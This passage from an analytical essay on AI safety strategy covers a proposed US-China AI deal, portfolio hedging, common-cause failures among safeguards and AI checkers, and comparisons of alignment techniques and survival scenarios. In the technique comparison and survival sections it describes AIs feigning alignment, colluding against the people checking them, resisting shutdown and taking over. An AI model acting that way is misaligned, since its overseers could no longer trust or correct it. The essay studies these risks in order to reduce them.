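The authors give Plan A no more than a 15% chance of happening, and both presidents have dismissed Amodei's milder proposal. One commenter complained that the story treats China as a single actor. A deal might make ordinary Chinese people rich while reducing the power of Xi Jinping and his inner circle, who would have to sign it. Another commenter replied that the leadership's alternative is to lose the race to the United States, which would put it in greater danger. This holds only if Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence is coming, and the same commenter thinks they still treat AI as an ordinary economic and military technology.

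American politics may be just as difficult. A reader of the announcement argued that a government frightened enough to make this deal would take over the AI companies. The United States has emergency powers over industry and once banned alcohol, and a takeover would be easier to explain to voters than a treaty. The reader also doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. *AI 2040* has the companies keep their models and customers, so a takeover would change the plan a great deal. It wouldn't rule out a deal with China, though, because inspectors can also visit a state laboratory.

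Other objections concern enforcement. China would build data centres in Canada and the United States would build them in Mongolia, so that each side could destroy the other's new computers if the deal failed. The software developer Kyle Corbitt can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres. Someone else pointed out that Mongolia's grid supplies only about two gigawatts. The authors answered that new power stations would be built alongside the data centres.

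The strongest practical objection came from a reader who concluded that governments can count chips and factories but could not slow progress in algorithms by more than about half. In the reader's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and its model then seems slightly cleverer. The American regulator has 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined because they worry that an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time anyone investigates, European and American companies have copied the method and nobody wants a diplomatic fight.

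Romeo Dean, another co-author, has said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, because openness alone would not discourage research enough. The plan therefore needs competent regulators. A version that limits chips more tightly, as Davidson proposes, would depend on them less.

The blog Bayesian Investor answers the charge that an international agreement is unattainable by citing the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. In the blog's view, the plan was not hopelessly far from succeeding, even though relations between the great powers were worse then than they are now. But it failed, and the superpowers took many years to reach a nuclear deal. The blog also predicts, with low confidence, that AI will cause enough alarm to get governments to negotiate. A low chance of agreement is a strong reason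 not to let Plan A replace the work on Plans C and D, but it doesn't justify ignoring Plan A if preparing for it takes few resources and the same inspections would serve a shutdown.

### Whether the plan could do harm

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped the authors improve the scenario before publication, criticises its whole approach. He calls it an optimistic forecast that mixes what the authors want with what they think is realistic, and says readers can't tell the two apart. His main example is the handover: alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the AIs take over in 2040. Ngo thinks most people could neither understand nor consent to such a change so quickly, and he had advised leaving out the dates. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that the authors would also prefer a slower handover, and points to a supplement that separates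 their hopes from their predictions. The reply clarifies their views, but readers who remember only the title will still think that safety advocates want AIs in charge by 2040.

Ngo also objects to planning around a race between the United States and China. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence, which would make both governments cautious. Assuming that they will race could then help cause one. The reply is that officials in Washington already see a race and would dismiss a plan that ignored it. Both points can be true. The August proposals partly meet Ngo's objection, because a government can adopt domestic rules to protect its citizens without first working out what China intends.

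If a deal collapsed, there would be more competitors as well as more chips. One commenter noted that under full openness, the world would go from one where Anthropic might build superintelligence to one where dozens of companies might. The authors replied that they expect better detection to rule out secret projects by 2040, but they did not address companies that had reached the ceiling openly.

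Some critics worry more about the deal lasting than about it failing, because a system that tracks nearly every AI chip could help a government watch or control its citizens. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the authors conceded that the United States and China might start with Plan A and slide into a more authoritarian version, but said that this was also an argument against the other plans, and that only a shutdown could claim to need less surveillance. The author added that Plan A would still work reasonably well if it allowed openly downloadable models and let many more customers use AI without the provider keeping records. Those changes would protect privacy, but governments could not withdraw a downloaded model if they later decided it was dangerous.

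Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objects that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the opposite is true. The plan's rising ceiling on AI capability supports this reply, since each step lets people study a slightly stronger AI before allowing the next. A race also involves trial and error, but leaves much less time to correct the errors. Krier's objection applies better to the plan's institutions, because two rival governments would have to agree again each time they wanted to change the rules.

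## Spreading effort across several approaches

Governments cannot race and follow Plan A at the same time, but people can prepare for both. With a portfolio, people pursue several approaches at once, so that if one fails, others are already under way. With a contingency plan, they rely on one approach and switch to another when they see it failing.

A portfolio takes more effort at the start, because people work on every approach whether or not they turn out to need it. A contingency plan takes less, but it depends on people noticing that the main plan has failed. With the earlier figures of 60% for the main plan and 50% for its fallback, pursuing both from the start gives an 80% chance of success. Keeping the fallback in reserve gives 72% if people have a 60% chance of noticing the failure in time.

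Dung and Mai recommend putting some effort into each approach. For example, it isn't clear whether current training methods will produce AIs that resist shutdown. Researchers have proposed other ways of training an AI so that it has no reason to resist, and developers could keep one ready without adopting it now.

### Plans that do not share their conditions

The plan that Dickens criticised needed eight conditions to all be true. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, he proposes choosing actions so that if one fails, another can still work. For example, action X needs condition A, action Y works even if A is false but needs condition B, and action Z works if A and B are both false but needs condition C.

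X could be alignment research, which needs alignment to be solvable in time. Y could be an international halt, which needs governments to agree. Z could be a system for detecting and disabling rogue AIs, which needs defenders to act quickly enough. If each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one holds. A depth-first plan that needed all three would have a 12.5% chance of succeeding.

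Dickens wants the most breadth in the choice of overall strategy, because a fallback strategy covers more possible futures than a fallback for one technical step. He considers Barnett and Scher's four scenarios the broadest published plan. He would also like governments to make AI companies plan for a list of possible futures, including different speeds of takeoff.

He suggests putting more effort into paths that depend on fewer conditions, but adds that the probability of all the conditions being met matters more than their number. A path with three independent conditions that are each 90% likely has a 73% chance of working, which is much better than a path with a single condition that is 20% likely.

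### When several safeguards fail together

Suppose a developer has three safeguards, any one of which can prevent a disaster, and each fails 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If instead half of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three, each still fails 20% of the time, but all three fail together about 10% of the time.

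Engineers call this a common-cause failure, which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines as several components failing from a shared root cause. A handbook from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes a simple model of it. If Q is the chance that one component fails and β is the share of its failures that hit every component at once, then

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

where (1 − β)Q is the independent part and βQ is the common part. With three safeguards, the chance that all fail is roughly

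βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

In the example, Q is 0.2 and β is 0.5, which gives 0.1 + 0.001, or 10.1%. Nearly all of that risk is the 0.1 from the common cause. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the total only to 10.01%, while one that failed half the time for unrelated reasons would lower it to about 5%.

Different kinds of equipment can still fail from a common cause. The NRC describes a 1998 case at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where motors drove some pumps and turbines drove others. Both kinds of pump used a seal called packing, which failed in both. The handbook lists shared design, maintenance, environment and working conditions as reasons components can fail together.

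Software has the same problem. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their versions often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

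Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped them in threes and took the majority answer, average failures fell by about two-thirds, from 387 to 131 per million tests, and 68% of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the groups would have averaged less than one failure each.

This matters for AI safety because companies increasingly use one AI to check another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when similar models write, defend and test software, they may all overlook the same flaw. It cites research that found models' errors became more alike as the models grew more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. A second AI checker may therefore add less protection as AI improves, even if each checker makes fewer mistakes.

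### Whether alignment techniques fail for the same reasons

Dung and Mai asked how far this problem affects alignment research. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

- Safety tax: the tax is too high for developers to accept.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in a sudden jump.
- Deception: the AI learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
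- Collusion: AIs that are supposed to check one another work together against people.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: the AI behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

The table shows which of these could defeat each technique, according to their summary.

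| Technique | How it works | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | All except safety tax and collusion |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers using written principles | All except safety tax |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except safety tax |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except deception; safety tax unclear |
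| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representation of ideas such as honesty | Deception and generalisation |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Safety tax; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | Safety tax and generalisation |

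The cheapest techniques share the most weaknesses. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have five in common, largely because all three adjust a model that has already gained most of its abilities from earlier training. A developer that used all three might seem to have three layers of protection, but one deceptive model could defeat them all.

Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since the only clear weakness they share is generalisation. Scientist AI and representation engineering share no clear weakness. But a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for years, so companies have little reason to build one. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less commercial pressure, might build one.

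A developer can't simply apply all seven techniques to one model. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, and Scientist AI needs a new kind of system. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering are easy to combine, but three of those four have the most weaknesses in common of the seven.

Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning, not experiment, and call them exploratory. Their discussion of iterated amplification is also less favourable than their summary, because in the discussion they acknowledge that deception and collusion could defeat the technique. More importantly, counting shared weaknesses gives likely and unlikely ones equal weight. Two techniques that share five very unlikely weaknesses could be a safer pair than two that share one likely weakness. The study also leaves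 out monitoring and safety tests, which might catch problems that training misses. Still, it gives a good reason to fund a less reliable technique over a more reliable one if the less reliable one fails for different reasons.

### Four ways humanity could survive

The same reasoning applies to whole strategies. Two of the philosophers who compared AI safety to a dangerous climb, Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne, later worked with Simon Goldstein on a list of ways humanity could survive AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

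- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful AIs do want to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They see a serious obstacle to each. Talent and money are pouring into AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though every country gains by continuing. AIs may compete with people for resources. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years.

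Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If t, c, a and o are the chances that the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, the risk is

(1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Each chance after t assumes that everything before it has failed. The table gives the main examples that Cappelen and colleagues work out.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
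|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist about each way of surviving, but the pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance would need to be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work to bring the risk down to 5%.

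The formula handles common causes correctly only if people enter the right numbers. For oversight, the right number is the chance that it works when alignment has already failed. This is lower than its chance in general, because an AI that opposes its makers will be harder to oversee. If oversight has a 50% chance in general but a 20% chance after alignment fails, the moderate optimist's risk is 10%, not the 6.25% that results from entering 50%.

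The list may also be incomplete. In a response, Leonard Dung pointed out that aligned AIs might restrain misaligned ones, and that leaving out ways of surviving makes the calculated risk an upper limit. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this but doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. If another way of surviving had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall to 5%.

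### Vredenburgh's response

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), objects that a plateau might not be enough to save humanity. She uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which come from a sudden event such as a nuclear war, and accumulative risks, which build up as society becomes more fragile. Before a financial crisis, for example, banks may hold less and less cash for years without visible harm, until a shock they could once have survived makes many of them fail. AI of limited ability could similarly weaken governments, armies and markets. She suggests testing society's resilience the way central banks test commercial banks.

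Cappelen and colleagues reply that if AI destroyed humanity slowly, it was still powerful enough to do so, which means there was no technical plateau by their definition. This keeps the model consistent but makes a technical plateau harder to achieve, so people should give it a lower chance. If the moderate optimist lowered that chance from 50% to 30%, the risk would rise to 8.75%.

Vredenburgh also thinks the definition of survival is too broad, because it includes a world where people live on in misery. Cappelen and colleagues agree that they left this possibility out, but consider it unlikely. They argue that an AI that took resources from people until they were barely surviving would probably go on to take the rest.

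Her other objections concern how a ban might come about. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, people should avoid choices with a large enough chance of very serious harm, but whether a choice is ruled out can depend on how many they consider together. Suppose regulators would ban anything with more than a 1% risk of catastrophe, and each of 100 new AI systems adds 0.1%. No single system would be banned, even though the total risk is almost 10%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that each year of development makes AI harder to give up and that regulators should count this too, though they concede that politicians may not do so.

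Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. They imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety system stops it, so nobody demands a ban, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They propose preparing in advance to turn any accident or near miss into support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

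Vredenburgh warns that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be using the victims merely as a means. The accident would also have to be bad enough to cause a ban but not bad enough to end civilisation, and a risk that builds up gradually might produce no warning accident. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they support neither causing accidents nor allowing them. But in their example, better safeguards can still make a ban less likely, so the two are not fully separate layers of protection.

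### Dividing effort between short and long timelines

Greenblatt weights plans by how likely the world is to follow them and how much risk they leave. People can divide their effort between timelines in a similar way. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines leverage as how much good a strategy is expected to do if a given timeline is correct. The value of preparing for a timeline is the timeline's probability multiplied by its leverage.

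For work to prevent an AI takeover, leverage is itself a product:

leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if no takeover happens

Forethought compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. One of its researchers estimated that a future without a takeover would be worth 29% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and another estimated 54% more. They worry more about a few people seizing power in the 2027 case. They also rate the 2035 case above the 2045 case, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045.

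If the 2027 and 2035 cases were equally likely, a person should prepare for 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case. If 2027 were twice as likely, they would need to reduce it by only about 0.65 to 0.77 times as much. The forecasts of November 2026 therefore strengthen the case for preparing for 2027, even if Forethought's estimates of leverage are right.

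Those estimates are very uncertain. One researcher valued the 2027 future at 21% of the best possible outcome and the other at about 4%. They admit that they might have reached the opposite ranking on another day. Their advice about who should do what is more useful because it depends less on these figures:

| Prepare for | Who or what it suits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now | Skilled people are scarcer than money, and there is no time to train more |
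| Medium timelines | Large funders | New organisations have time to grow and use the money well |
| Long timelines | Work on how good the future will be if there is no takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI | Humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover, so this work is more likely to matter |

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for a wide range of dates. His median date for AI that could take over the world and would double the rate of scientific progress is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away. He gives such AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results loses only about a fifth of its expected value. If someone put that chance at 70%, the project would keep only 30% of its value, and they should choose it only if it would do more than 3.3 times as much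 good as one with immediate results.

Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early AI, while specialists in AI risk may do too little to prepare for late AI. But he doesn't want every individual to hedge (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). He thinks someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it, and someone who can help this year should keep doing so, as long as somebody prepares for each plausible timeline.

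### Where the comparison with investment fails

Safety strategies can interfere with each other much more directly than financial investments do. Buying shares in two companies does not usually make either one less profitable. But if a donor pays to bring AGI forward by six months and also pays for a campaign that delays it by six months, the date stays the same, and the donor has spent the money without hedging against being wrong about timing.

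Some measures hardly interfere with other approaches. A commenter on Dickens's post suggested paying writers for stories in which AIs behave well, in the hope that future models would learn from them. The commenter doubted that this would have much effect but noted that it was cheap, harmed nobody and could run alongside any other strategy.

Investors also receive the combined return on everything they own, so a good share can make up for a bad one, but the world gets only one outcome. Suppose five developers each try a different alignment method, and each method has a 90% chance of working. If they test the methods safely and everyone then adopts one that works, the effort fails only if all five methods fail, which is extremely unlikely if they are independent. If all five developers instead launch superintelligences, and one misaligned system is enough to kill everyone, humanity's chance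 of survival is only 59%. Using several methods therefore helps much more in research than in deployment.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case where the outcome would be more like an investor's. If half of all superintelligences were aligned and bargained peacefully with the rest, humanity might be guaranteed half the world's resources, which most people would prefer to an even chance of all or nothing. But if the AIs fought, or if misaligned AIs could easily kill everyone, having some aligned AIs might not help.

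Investors can put a small amount into each of hundreds of companies, but spreading researchers that thinly could leave every approach with too few people. Even when each group is large enough, splitting helps only if the approaches fail for different reasons. Suppose researchers could give one approach a 40% chance of success or three approaches a 30% chance each. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. If a shared weakness means they always succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30%, and concentrating on one approach would be better.

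### When people hold different plans

Nobody manages humanity's efforts as a single portfolio. Companies build frontier models, campaigners demand a halt, and researchers choose whatever problem seems most promising. This can work well by accident, because different plans can support each other even when their backers disagree about which is more likely to succeed. A campaigner who wins a two-year delay gives alignment researchers two more years to work, and a researcher who shows that a model deceives its makers helps the campaigner make the case for a halt.

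Other combinations conflict. A company that hurries towards AGI leaves less time to negotiate a treaty, even if the company and the negotiators both sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe. Calling this a portfolio would hide the damage one strategy does to the other. To spot such conflicts, planners can ask whether supporters of one plan would still welcome the other work if their own plan turned out to be the right one. Supporters of a treaty could welcome alignment research on existing models, but not a faster race to build stronger ones.

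Having some people push for speed and others against it also doesn't lead to a moderate pace, because one developer can push the frontier forward alone, while a pause needs almost every leading developer to take part. If nine out of ten equally advanced developers stopped and the tenth carried on, AI would keep advancing, though perhaps more slowly. The most impatient developer's plan would then have far more influence than its share of the field suggests.

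Opponents could sometimes gain by cooperating. Suppose one donor plans to spend $10 million lobbying for faster AI development and another plans to spend the same amount lobbying against it. If the campaigns would cancel out, both donors would do better to spend the $20 million on something they both want, such as protecting powerful models from theft. Each would need to trust that the other had really planned to spend the money on lobbying. The side that expected to win would have less reason to agree, and in late 2026 the companies that want to keep building have far more money than the people who want them to stop.
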